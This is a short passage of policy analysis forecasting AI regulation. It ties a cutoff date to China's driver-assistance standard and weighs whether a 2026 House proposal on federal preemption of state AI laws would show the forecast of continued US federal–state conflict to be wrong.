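The last date is October 2027 because China issued its compulsory standard for driver assistance about 15 months after the Xiaomi crash, and I allow the same interval after July 2026. Britain's proposed amendment on AI-related cyber incidents could meet the test if parliament passes it in time.

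The American forecast is the most useful of the five because the competing explanations predict different outcomes. Regulatory habit implies continued conflict between Washington and the states, while rivalry with China implies one national law. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a proposal made in the House in June. If Congress passed even this temporary preemption, the forecast of continued conflict should count as wrong, since Congress would have done for AI what it twice failed to do for cars.
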